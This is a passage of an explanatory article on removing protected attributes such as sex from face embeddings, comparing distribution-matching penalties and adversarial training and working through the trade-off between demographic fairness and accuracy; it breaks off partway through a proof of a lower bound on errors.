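# Removing protected attributes from face embeddings: the trade-off between accuracy and demographic fairness

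## Face embeddings, protected attributes and group disparities

A face embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a photograph of a face. Software uses these numbers, instead of the image, to recognise people or describe their appearance. The numbers usually encode a person's sex, age and ethnicity, even when the network was not trained to predict them, and a classifier that takes the embedding as input can then perform differently across groups. For example, it may detect blond hair reliably in women but miss it in men. Sex and ethnicity are protected attributes in this setting, which means that predictions should not depend on them. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the embeddings of different groups become less alike. Such penalties tend to reduce disparities between groups, but they often reduce accuracy too. Researchers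 study how much accuracy is lost, why, and when developers can avoid the loss.

### How an embedding comes to encode sex and ethnicity

A face recognition network passes the pixel values of an image through many layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training usually adjusts the weights until the final layer can correctly identify the person in most photographs from among the thousands of people in the training data. Engineers then drop the final layer and keep the output of the one before it, a vector called an embedding or, in *PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021), a face descriptor. Photographs of the same person tend to have embeddings that are close together, while those of different people are further apart. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) examined two recognition networks, FaceNet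 and ArcFace, which output 128 and 512 numbers per face respectively. An embedding that a recognition system stores to represent an enrolled person is called a template.

To find out what an embedding encodes, researchers freeze the network, compute embeddings for faces with known labels, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the embedding alone. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "male", for example, when the total exceeds zero. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) also train small neural networks as probes, since these can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot. Practical classifiers are often built the same way. In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) train an encoder,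 freeze it, and fit a classifier on its output. The attribute this classifier is trained to predict, such as blond hair or a beard, is called the target attribute.

Terhörst and colleagues used a single probe to predict many attributes at once, with two shared layers followed by a separate branch for each attribute. They kept all of a person's photographs in either the training or the test data. On CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, the probe predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 98.9% from FaceNet embeddings and 98.4% from ArcFace embeddings, where guessing gives 50%. The corresponding figures were 91.9% and 90.1% for blond hair, and 92.1% and 90.8% for the absence of a beard. A recognition system might be expected to ignore hair colour and beards, because they change from one photograph to the next, yet they were easier to predict than the shape of the nose or mouth.

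The results for ethnicity differed more between models. On a smaller dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, the same kind of probe identified the labels Asian, White and Black with a balanced accuracy of 95% to 97% from FaceNet embeddings, but only 63% to 74% from ArcFace embeddings. ArcFace embeddings may still contain information about ethnicity, because a probe can also fail when the pattern is too complex for it or when it has too few examples. The researchers had discarded about half of the dataset's labels as unreliable before training, which left fewer examples to learn from. A high score is easier to interpret, because a probe that scores 98% when predicting the sex of people it has never seen must be getting that information from the embedding.

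A network trained on identity also encodes sex because it helps distinguish people. Dhar and colleagues point out that a given identity generally goes with one sex and one skin tone. A feature that separates men from women therefore rules out a large share of the wrong identities, so training strengthens it. The same link makes sex harder to remove from a face embedding than, for instance, the background scene from a representation of an action, since the scene has no fixed tie to the action.

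An encoder trained on attributes instead of identities can also learn information about protected groups. Park and colleagues studied a training loss that pulls together the embeddings of images with the same target label and pushes the others apart. They proved, for an idealised dataset in which each target class is correlated with a different group to the same degree, that this loss falls as the embeddings carry more information about the group. If the target is blond hair and it is correlated with being a woman, the loss does not distinguish between cues for the two, so the encoder learns both.

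### CelebA and its base rates

Much of the evidence on hair colour and facial hair comes from CelebA, which contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image has 40 yes-or-no attribute labels. According to a description repeated in *Fairness GAN* (2018), the labellers were 50 paid men and women, aged 20 to 30, whom a labelling company recruited in mainland China. One of the labels is "Male". Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, stress that this label records how someone classified a face from its appearance and does not establish the person's biological sex or gender identity. Below, "women" and "men" are shorthand for the label's two values.

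Four labels describe hair colour (black, blond, brown and gray) and five describe facial hair (5 o'clock shadow, goatee, mustache, sideburns and "No Beard"). The facial-hair labels are unusually detailed, as several other datasets compared in *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) have only one such label or none. However, *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) judged 39% of a sample of faces labelled as bearded to be mislabelled.

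Both target attributes are far more common in one sex. The training portion of CelebA has 162,770 images, of which 94,509 show women and 68,261 show men, according to *CAT* (2022), a paper on balancing face datasets. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 1,387 of the images show blond men, so about 2% of the men are blond. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that 94% of blond faces are women's. Combining that share with the other counts, and allowing for rounding, gives a rate of between 21% and 25% for women. The base-rate gap, the difference between groups in how often the target attribute is truly present, is therefore around 21 percentage points.

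The gap is reversed for beards and is about twice as large. Women make up 70% of the faces labeled "No Beard" and, to the nearest percent, none of those with a goatee, mustache or sideburns. If nearly every woman has the "No Beard" label, these figures imply that about 40% of the men have a beard.

Neither gap is extreme for CelebA. After excluding pairs with too few images in any combination, He and colleagues measured the same gap for 85 pairs of attributes and found values from 0 to 68 points, though most of the pairs are better suited to illustrating statistical association than any real fairness concern. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) similarly set aside a third of the 39 attributes other than "Male" because fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the images of one sex had the attribute.

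How well these rates carry over to other photographs depends on the attribute. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) reports that commercial face-analysis software detected facial hair on 70% of the white men and 90% of the Black men in MORPH, another face dataset, but on at most 0.5% of the women in either group. In a second dataset, the researchers' own, the figures were 25% for men and zero for women. Men have more facial hair than women in all of these datasets, but the size of the gap varies considerably with who is pictured. In *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) distinguish intrinsic dependence, where the target and protected attribute are really related, from spurious correlation, where they only appear related in the data. The link between beards and sex is intrinsic. Blond hair fits neither category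 as well, since a celebrity's hair colour depends heavily on dye and on styling conventions that differ by sex.

### Sex as a shortcut

When a trait is more common in one sex, a classifier can reduce its errors by using sex to predict it. Suppose a photograph shows ambiguous hair, such as dark blond hair under warm light, and that hair of this appearance is four times as frequent among blond people as among everyone else, in both sexes. If 23% of women and 2% of men are blond, the odds that a woman with such hair counts as blond are 4 × 23/77, or about 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 54%. For a man, the odds are 4 × 2/98, and the probability is under 8%. A classifier that minimises its average error will therefore label the woman blond and the man not blond, on identical evidence from the hair. Sex is an even stronger predictor of beards. Once the embedding indicates a woman, the answer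 is almost certainly "no beard", and the appearance of the chin hardly affects the prediction.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and sex. On the training images, its accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. The network had evidently memorised its few blond men without learning anything that would help it classify new ones. Because the experiment trained the whole network, the figures do not transfer directly to a probe on a frozen embedding, but a probe could also use sex as a shortcut when sex can be predicted from the embedding with 98% accuracy.

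Deleting the sex label from the training data would not stop a classifier from using information about sex. Park and He grouped CelebA's attributes by how often they occur together. "Blond Hair" and "No Beard" were in a cluster with heavy makeup, lipstick and earrings, while goatees, mustaches and sideburns were in one with "Male" and neckties. The correlation between lipstick and "Male" is −0.79. A classifier that never sees a sex label can still learn that faces with lipstick are more often blond. Dehdashtian and colleagues illustrate the general problem with credit scoring, where a postcode can stand in for race after the lender has removed race from the file.

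### Measuring disparity and accuracy

Write Y for the true value of the target attribute (1 for blond, 0 for not blond), Ŷ for the classifier's prediction and A for the group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly blond people whom the classifier calls blond, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without blond hair whom it calls blond, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), and the true negative rate (TNR) is 1 − FPR. The disparity measures are differences between groups, following the criteria that Dehdashtian and colleagues set out:

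- demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men)|
- equal opportunity gap = |TPR(women) − TPR(men)|
- equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR(women) − TPR(men)| and |FPR(women) − FPR(men)|

Equalized odds strictly involves two differences. A paper can reduce them to a single figure by taking the larger or the mean, so two papers can report different values for the same classifier.

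Accuracy needs a definition too, because a plain percentage of correct answers flatters a classifier when one class is rare. Balanced accuracy gives both classes the same weight:

- balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

The following counts are invented, with base rates close to those of CelebA.

| True hair colour and prediction | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, predicted blond | 207 | 10 | 217 |
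| Blond, predicted not blond | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Not blond, predicted blond | 77 | 10 | 87 |
| Not blond, predicted not blond | 693 | 970 | 1,663 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The classifier labels 284 of the 1,000 women blond (207 + 77) and 20 of the 1,000 men, so the demographic parity gap is 28.4% − 2.0% = 26.4 points. The base-rate gap in the data is 23% − 2% = 21 points, so the classifier widens it. The true positive rate is 207/230 = 90% for women and 10/20 = 50% for men, an equal opportunity gap of 40 points. The false positive rates are 77/770 = 10% and 10/980 = 1%, a gap of 9 points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of these two gaps, 40 points, or 24.5 points if defined as their mean.

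Across both groups, the true positive rate is 217/250 = 86.8% and the true negative rate is 1,663/1,750 = 95.0%, so balanced accuracy is 90.9%. Plain accuracy is 94%. A useless classifier that labels nobody blond would still have a plain accuracy of 87.5%, and all three of its disparity gaps would be zero. Of these measures, only balanced accuracy, at 50%, would show that the classifier is useless.

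The pooled balanced accuracy of 90.9% is higher than the figure for either women (90.0%) or men (74.5%). Most of the blond people in the table are women, and the classifier rarely misses blond hair in women. More than half of the people who aren't blond are men, and the classifier rarely labels them blond. Pooling therefore raises the score of a classifier that relies on sex, and a method that removes information about sex can lower the pooled score even if the classifier recognizes blond hair no worse than before.

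A classifier that made no mistakes would have equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps of zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 21 points, the same as the base-rate gap. Closing the parity gap would require some errors. This is why Dehdashtian and colleagues report the objection that demographic parity ignores the true label.

### Telling attributes apart and telling people apart

"Discriminative accuracy" has two meanings for face embeddings. In attribute classification, it means telling blond from not blond, or bearded from clean-shaven, and balanced accuracy measures it. In face recognition, it means telling one person from another. A verification system compares two embeddings and declares a match when they are similar enough. Its true positive rate is the share of genuine pairs (two photographs of one person) that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of pairs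 of different people that it accepts. Dhar and colleagues fix the false positive rate, typically at a very low level because real systems tend to operate below one in 10,000, and define gender bias as the absolute difference between the true positive rates for pairs of men and pairs of women.

Accuracy at classifying attributes and accuracy at verifying faces need not change together. A blond-hair classifier has to detect hair colour, but for verification hair colour is mostly a nuisance, since people dye their hair and still expect the system to recognise them. An embedding could lose all information about hair colour and still match faces well. A reported loss of "accuracy" after the removal of sex therefore means little without knowing which task the researchers tested.

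An operator might want to remove a protected attribute from face embeddings for fairness, so that classifiers and matching systems built on them have less information with which to treat groups differently. A separate reason is privacy, because anyone who obtains a database of templates and the network that produced them can train a probe on other, labelled faces and use it to infer the sex or ethnicity of people who supplied their photographs only for recognition.

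## How distribution-matching penalties change an embedding

If women's and men's embeddings had exactly the same distribution, no probe could tell the groups apart better than by guessing, and every classifier built on the embeddings would label equal shares of women and men blond. A distribution-matching penalty moves an encoder towards that state during training. It changes the objective from the task loss alone to

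L = L_task + λ · D(P_w, P_m)

where L_task measures errors in predicting the target attribute, P_w and P_m are the distributions of women's and men's embeddings, and D is a distance that equals zero when the two distributions are identical. The fairness weight λ sets how strongly the distance counts, and λ = 0 gives the unconstrained baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, fit a range of existing penalties into this form. The penalties differ in the distance they use and in whether it compares embeddings or predictions.

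### One training step

Neural networks train on small random batches of images. A batch of 128 CelebA images contains on average 74 women and 54 men, and one training step with the penalty goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes an embedding for each of the 128 images.
2. A classifier on top of the encoder predicts the target attribute, and comparing its predictions with the true labels gives L_task.
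3. The training program uses the sex labels to split the embeddings into a set of 74 and a set of 54.
4. It estimates D from these two sets.
5. It calculates how L would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L.

The penalty depends only on the encoder, so only L_task updates the classifier's weights. After training, the developer no longer needs the penalty or the sex labels. An encoder that gave every face the same embedding would make D zero, and only the task loss prevents this.

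The choice of D determines which differences between the groups the training removes. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, in *Metrizing Fairness*, describe a family of distances. Each distance uses a set of test functions, and each function turns an embedding into a single number. The distance is the largest difference, across all functions in the set, between a function's average over women and its average over men. A richer set detects more kinds of difference, but makes the distance harder to estimate from a batch.

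### Why equal means are not enough

The simplest penalty is ‖μ_w − μ_m‖², the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two groups in the batch. A stricter version adds ‖C_w − C_m‖², the squared difference between the groups' covariance matrices, which show how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. Both penalties take little computation to estimate.

Two groups can have the same mean and still be perfectly separable. In a one-dimensional embedding, for example, half the women could have the value −1 and the other half +1, while all the men have 0. Both means are 0, yet a probe that predicts "woman" whenever the value is more than 0.5 away from 0 is always correct. Matching variances as well would rule out this case, since the variance is 1 for the women and 0 for the men. But the groups could still be separable if one man in eight had the value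 −2, one in eight had +2 and the rest had 0. The men would then have the same mean (0) and variance (1) as the women, while the two groups would still have no values in common.

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that pushes each group towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every coordinate, by adding up σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ² over groups and coordinates. The paper shows that when the groups' means are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression for predicting sex gives every coordinate a weight of zero, so it can only guess. This is because the slope of the loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference in means, and the loss has only one minimum. A small neural network may still be able to predict sex when the means are equal.

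The guarantee also covers only the prediction of sex. In the example with women at −1 and +1, a linear classifier for some other attribute might label everyone above 0.5 positive. It would then label half the women and none of the men positive, a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points, even though the two groups have identical means.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared distance is

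MMD² = average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 × average k(woman, man)

If women's and men's embeddings have the same distribution, a woman's embedding is on average as similar to a man's as to another woman's, so the terms in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel and it is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

The earlier example can be worked by hand with σ = 1, two women at −1 and +1, and two men at 0. Embeddings 1 unit apart have similarity exp(−1/2) = 0.6065, and embeddings 2 units apart have similarity exp(−2) = 0.1353.

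- Women with women: two of the four ordered pairs match a point with itself (1) and two span a distance of 2 (0.1353), so the average is 0.5677.
- Men with men: all the points coincide, so the average is 1.
- Women with men: every pair is a distance of 1 apart, so the average is 0.6065.

MMD² is therefore 0.5677 + 1 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.355, although the means are equal. During training, the last term pulls each woman's embedding towards nearby men's embeddings, and vice versa. The other two terms spread out each group.

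The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. With σ = 10, the same four points give an MMD² of 0.00007, because a very wide kernel responds to little besides the difference in means. With σ = 0.1, points at different positions have practically zero similarity, so small movements change nothing and the encoder gets no useful signal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) sets σ from the mean distance between embeddings and sums five kernels, with bandwidths from one eighth of that value to twice it. A single kernel gave results of a similar size in the paper's experiments.

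Rychener and colleagues prove that the plain estimate is also too high on average, especially for small batches, because random samples from the same distribution usually differ. Suppose men and women both had the values −1 and +1 in equal shares, so the true distance was zero. With two people per group, the formula above would still average 0.43, which is more than the distance between the different groups in the worked example. With 100 people per group, the excess would be 0.009. An encoder can reduce this excess by bunching all faces together, without making the embedding fairer.

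The standard correction leaves out pairs that match a point with itself. This makes the estimate right on average, though it can be negative for a single batch (−0.08 for the four points above). The correction also requires at least two people from each group, so Rychener and colleagues extend a batch until it has them. Larger batches make either estimate more precise, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least 8,192 embeddings to remove gender from text data, but found that batches of 512 often still gave competitive results.

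### Relatives of MMD

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) asks whether embeddings and group labels are statistically independent. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, estimate it as

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

Here K is the table of similarities between all n embeddings in the batch, L is the corresponding table for their group labels, and H is a matrix that subtracts row and column averages. The result is large when people from the same group have unusually similar embeddings. If L contains 1 for two people of the same group and 0 otherwise, and a share p of the batch is women, the formula reduces to 2p²(1 − p)² times the plain estimate of MMD². With two groups of equal size, HSIC is one eighth of MMD², so a fairness weight of 8 on HSIC has the same effect as a weight of 1 on MMD². HSIC is more useful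 when the protected attribute, such as age in years, does not divide people into groups.

A weakness of HSIC is that it sums many patterns of dependence into one number. Akbari and colleagues train an encoder to keep its HSIC with the target high while lowering its HSIC with the protected attribute. They argue that such training tends to give up weak patterns useful for the target, because these contribute little to the total. To save computation, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) replaces the table of similarities with random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency evaluated at each embedding.

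The characteristic function distance uses the same kind of waves. For a frequency t, the characteristic function φ(t) of a group is the average of exp(i⟨t, z⟩) over its embeddings z, where i is the imaginary unit. Two distributions are identical exactly when their characteristic functions are equal at every frequency, so the squared distance is the average of |φ_w(t) − φ_m(t)|² over randomly drawn t. In the worked example, φ_w(t) = cos t and φ_m(t) = 1. These differ most at t = π but are equal at t = 2π, so comparing them at a single frequency can miss the difference. Averaged over frequencies from a standard normal distribution, the squared distance is 0.355. This equals MMD² with σ = 1 because a Gaussian kernel is itself an average of such waves.

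Sinigaglia and colleagues do not compare the groups with each other directly. They compare each group with a standard normal distribution, whose characteristic function is exp(−‖t‖²/2), and add up the results:

penalty = sum over groups of the average over k random frequencies of |exp(−‖t‖²/2) − φ̂_group(t)|²

where φ̂_group is the estimate from the batch. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income from census records, this method and their mean-and-variance penalty both kept task accuracy at 85.0%. Deep neural networks could then recover sex with an accuracy of only 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The number of frequencies needed for a reliable estimate grows quickly with the length of the embedding, however, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can be less effective in high dimensions. Adult has far fewer features per person than the 128 or 512 numbers of a face embedding, so the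 result may not carry over.

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence that Liu and colleagues propose compares two probability densities p and q by how much they overlap:

D_CS = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² · ∫q²) ]

The Cauchy-Schwarz estimator uses the same three averages as MMD but takes their logarithms: log(women with women) + log(men with men) − 2 log(women with men). The logarithms matter when the groups are far apart. If all women were at 0 and all men at 5, MMD² with σ = 1 would be within 0.00001 of its maximum of 2, and the Cauchy-Schwarz estimate would be 25. Moving the men slightly closer would hardly change MMD² but would sharply reduce the Cauchy-Schwarz estimate.

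Liu and colleagues also argue that their Cauchy-Schwarz divergence gives a tighter bound than its rivals, but they prove only that it is never larger than Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard distance, for normal distributions. A smaller value does not by itself mean that later classifiers will treat the groups more equally. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, their penalty cut the demographic parity gap from 16.5 to 2.4 points and lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 83.3%. MMD reached a gap of 2.5 points at 81.9% accuracy, and HSIC reached 2.7 points at 82.9%, so the choice among these distances made little difference to parity but changed accuracy by up to 1.4 points.

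### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other:

W(P_w, P_m) = the minimum, over all ways of pairing women with men, of the average distance ‖z − z′‖ within pairs

For embeddings with a single number and groups of equal size, the best pairing sorts the women and the men by value and matches them in order. In the worked example, each woman is a distance of 1 from the man she is paired with, so W = 1. For longer embeddings, the training program has to search for the best pairing in every batch. A common shortcut adds an entropy term that spreads each person over several partners, which makes the answer approximate. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) describes this shortcut for the squared version of the distance.

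Unlike MMD, the Wasserstein distance needs no bandwidth and keeps growing as the groups move apart. Its main drawback is the time and memory needed to compute it. Rychener and colleagues compared an MMD-type penalty with an earlier method that used the entropy shortcut. On a small dataset about drug use, the two gave similar results, but training took 7 seconds with the MMD-type penalty and 416 seconds with the earlier method. On Adult, the earlier method ran out of memory. Part of the gap arose because the earlier method processed the whole dataset at every step instead of small batches.

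All of these distances share a further weakness, which appears when the women in the worked example move from −1 and +1 to −0.5 and +0.5 while the men stay at 0:

| Distance | Women at −1 and +1 | Women at −0.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference in means | 0 | 0 |
| MMD², σ = 1 | 0.355 | 0.038 |
| HSIC, σ = 1 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz, σ = 1 | 0.434 | 0.031 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 0.5 |
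| Accuracy of the best probe | 100% | 100% |

When the kernel bandwidth σ is fixed, an encoder can reduce the MMD² penalty by shrinking its embeddings. Halving every embedding cuts MMD² by almost 90%, but a probe can still predict the protected attribute equally well by using a lower threshold. Choosing σ from the current embeddings prevents this, because σ then shrinks with them and the kernel values stay the same. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* recalculates σ for every batch from the median distance between embeddings, and sets a minimum σ so that the kernel does not become degenerate.

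### A limit on every later classifier

Total variation distance does not change when the embeddings shrink. It considers every possible set B of embeddings and takes the largest difference between the groups in the share that falls inside:

TV(P_w, P_m) = the maximum, over all sets B, of |P_w(B) − P_m(B)|

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) shows why the total variation distance between women's and men's embeddings limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses them. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of embeddings, between the shares of women and men whose embeddings fall in the set. The embeddings that a classifier labels blond are one such set, so the classifier's parity gap cannot exceed the distance. If the distance is 0.05, no later classifier can have a parity gap above 5 percentage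 points, whatever its target and even if someone designed it to discriminate. For equalized odds, the same argument applies separately to people who are truly blond and people who are not.

The total variation distance (TV) also determines the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe for the protected attribute, which is (1 + TV)/2. A distance of 0.05 therefore corresponds to 52.5%. The probe that predicted sex from FaceNet embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 98.9%, so the distance was at least 0.978. The limit on the parity gap was then at least 97.8 points out of a possible 100. A hair-colour classifier on those embeddings could still have a much smaller gap, because total variation is the largest gap that any classifier could have.

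Developers cannot use total variation as the penalty because its estimate from a batch is always 1. In a batch of 74 women and 54 men, no two embeddings are exactly equal, so some set B contains all the women and none of the men. The distances that can be estimated from a batch give the same protection only when they are exactly zero. If all women were at 0 and all men at 0.001, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.001 and MMD² with σ = 1 would be about one millionth, but total variation would be 1 and a probe could separate the groups perfectly. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) makes the related point that the Wasserstein distance limits only classifiers whose output changes gradually with the embedding, whereas the best adversary generally jumps from one answer to the other.

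Balunović and colleagues use a different kind of encoder, a normalizing flow, to estimate total variation. The network is invertible, so they can calculate the probability density of each embedding from that of the original data. The best possible probe predicts whichever group has the higher density, and the researchers can compute its accuracy directly. On Adult, they calculated that no probe could recover sex with an accuracy above 61.1%. The neural network they trained as a check reached 59.6%, and task accuracy was 84.4%. The guarantee holds for the estimated density of the original data, and the researchers note that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data. The method also trains a separate encoder for each group, so it can't process a person's data unless their sex is provided.

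### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the distance formula with a second neural network, the adversary, which is trained to predict sex from the embedding. In the version by Madras and colleagues, training alternates between two steps. The first updates the adversary to improve its predictions while the encoder stays fixed. The second updates the encoder and the classifier to improve the prediction of the target and worsen the adversary's prediction of sex.

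The adversary's success rate measures how well one particular network can recover sex. The best possible probe may do far better, so the rate gives only a lower bound on total variation, and limiting later classifiers requires an upper bound. Balunović and colleagues compared weaker and stronger adversaries on the Adult dataset. They trained Madras and colleagues' method against an adversary with one hidden layer of 8 units, and adversaries of that size then recovered sex with 72% accuracy. A network with three layers of 200 units reached 85% on the same embeddings. With another adversarial method, the original type of adversary scored 50%, no better than guessing, but one that first applied a simple preprocessing step to the embeddings reached 85%.

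Adversarial training can also be unstable. Balunović and colleagues ran it 100 times from different starting points on a two-dimensional toy problem that has a perfect solution, and the runs rarely produced embeddings that hid the group. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that, on CelebA hair colour, it lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 79.7% without narrowing the gap between the sexes, which went from 6.3 to 6.8 points. The standard deviation of that gap was 2.0 points, compared with 0.1 for the unconstrained baseline.

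MMD also resembles an adversary, since it finds the test function that best separates the groups among all sufficiently smooth ones. But a formula gives this function exactly, so there is no adversary whose training could fail. If the MMD is small but not zero, a probe outside that set of functions can still find information about the group. Embeddings therefore need to be tested with strong probes after either MMD or adversarial training. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains each neural-network probe three times and reports the highest accuracy as the leakage, because a single probe may fail by chance.

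### Matching embeddings or outputs

A penalty can compare the groups' embeddings or only the final classifier's outputs. An output is a single number per face, so its distribution is much easier to estimate from a batch. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) presents Logits-MMD, an early example of the second approach for face images. It compares logits, the classifier's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, equal shares of each group exceed any threshold, so the developer can change the threshold later without making the shares unequal.

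Chung and colleagues compared MMD with two earlier ways of matching scores. One assumes the scores follow a normal distribution, which fits badly when they have several peaks. The other sorts the scores into a histogram, so the result depends on the width of the bins. For the CelebA label "Big Nose", with sex as the protected attribute, the unconstrained baseline had an equalized odds gap of 21.4 points and an accuracy of 84.7%. Both earlier methods reduced the gap to about 14 points, while Logits-MMD reduced it to 0.5 points with an accuracy of 82.4%.

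Matching the output distributions protects against disparity only in the classifier used in training. The embedding may still encode sex as long as the last layer does not use it, so a developer who trains a new classifier on the same embedding could bring the disparity back. Matching outputs also does not protect privacy, because a probe predicts sex from the embedding itself. Matching the embedding distributions protects later classifiers too, to the extent that the match is good, but it removes information about sex even from parts of the embedding that the current classifier ignores.

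### Matching overall or within each target class

The penalty in the objective above compares all women with all men, which corresponds to demographic parity. The alternative is to compare blond women with blond men and, separately, the remaining women with the remaining men:

L = L_task + λ · [ D(blond women, blond men) + D(other women, other men) ]

Matching the groups' distributions within each class corresponds to equalized odds, and Logits-MMD works this way. The within-class and overall penalties can differ even for a perfect embedding. If an embedding is a single number, 1 for blond faces and 0 for all others, the overall total variation distance equals the base-rate gap, about 0.21 in CelebA. The overall version therefore penalises the embedding even though it contains only the correct hair colour. Within each class all the values are identical, so the within-class penalty is zero.

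In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Adult, the overall MMD penalty cut the parity gap to 2.5 points but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, from 8.4 to about 17.5 points. HSIC had a similar effect. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty also compares the groups overall, but it reduced the equal opportunity gap by 73%, so overall matching does not always widen that gap. A developer who cares about equal opportunity would still do better to target it directly than to rely on a particular distance measure to produce it.

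Within-class matching needs a target label for every training image, and enough images in every combination of group and class. Blond men are so rare in CelebA that a random batch of 128 training images contains 1.1 of them on average, and about 70% of such batches contain fewer than two. In those batches, the unbiased estimate of MMD can't be calculated, and the biased one is mostly noise. Larger batches help, as does oversampling the rare combination.

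### Retraining the encoder or transforming its output

The procedure described so far trains the encoder itself. Akbari and colleagues distinguish this kind of fine-tuning from post-hoc methods, which transform embeddings the encoder has already computed. An operator who has stored templates but not the original photographs can only use post-hoc methods. These can discard or rearrange what an embedding contains, but they cannot extract a better cue to hair colour from the image. A retrained encoder can, although retraining takes more computation and requires access to the network. One variant, MMD feature distillation, trains a new network to match the features of an existing one.

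LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's post-hoc method, projects the embeddings onto a smaller space of r dimensions, chosen to minimize the MMD between the groups. It uses no target labels, so there is no task loss to balance, and r controls the trade-off instead of λ. Lowering r removes more information about the protected attribute, but also more of all other information.

The researchers tested their method on embeddings of nearly 400,000 short biographies, from which a probe could originally predict gender with 99.4% accuracy and occupation with 80.0%. After they reduced the embeddings to 10 dimensions, the probe still predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. MMD had not fully removed the difference in means, because nothing in its formula gives the means priority. The researchers therefore first removed that difference with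 LEACE, a method for erasing linear information, and then applied their own method. With 50 dimensions, accuracy was 54.1% for both gender and occupation. With 150 dimensions, it was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation. These are text embeddings, and face embeddings may behave differently, but the weakness in MMD does not depend on the type of data.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, is also post-hoc but is not limited to projections. It passes the embeddings through a series of small networks, each of which slightly lowers their HSIC with the protected attribute while keeping it high with the original embeddings and, where labels exist, with the target. They chose gradual steps because training a single network towards these conflicting goals is likely to end in a poor compromise. In their experiments on language models, the method preserved more useful information when the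 original embeddings came from more capable models, which already kept different attributes better separated.

Other post-hoc methods rearrange the embedding space instead of shrinking it. *FairSplit* (2026) decomposes the space for fair classification. Montesuma trains a network that moves each group's members towards a barycenter, a distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to all the groups. Montesuma lists fairness among the applications. The network takes the group as an input because the direction in which it moves a member depends on the group. To remove sex from face embeddings this way, an operator would have to record or guess each person's sex.

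## Why equalising the groups costs accuracy

If a penalty makes the distributions of women's and men's embeddings identical, every classifier that uses those embeddings must satisfy demographic parity, meaning it predicts each label at the same rate for both groups. When the true rates differ, the classifier must make some mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on the number of mistakes in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

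### The lower bound

For each group, let b be the base rate, p the share of people the classifier labels positive, and Err the share it misclassifies. The proof has three steps.

1. Within a group, p can differ from b only because of mistakes. Each false positive adds one person to the positive count and each missed positive removes one, so |b − p| ≤ Err.
2. The distance between the two base rates is no longer than a detour through the two predicted shares: |b_w − b_m| ≤ |b_w − p_w| + |p_w − p_m| + |p_m − b_m|.
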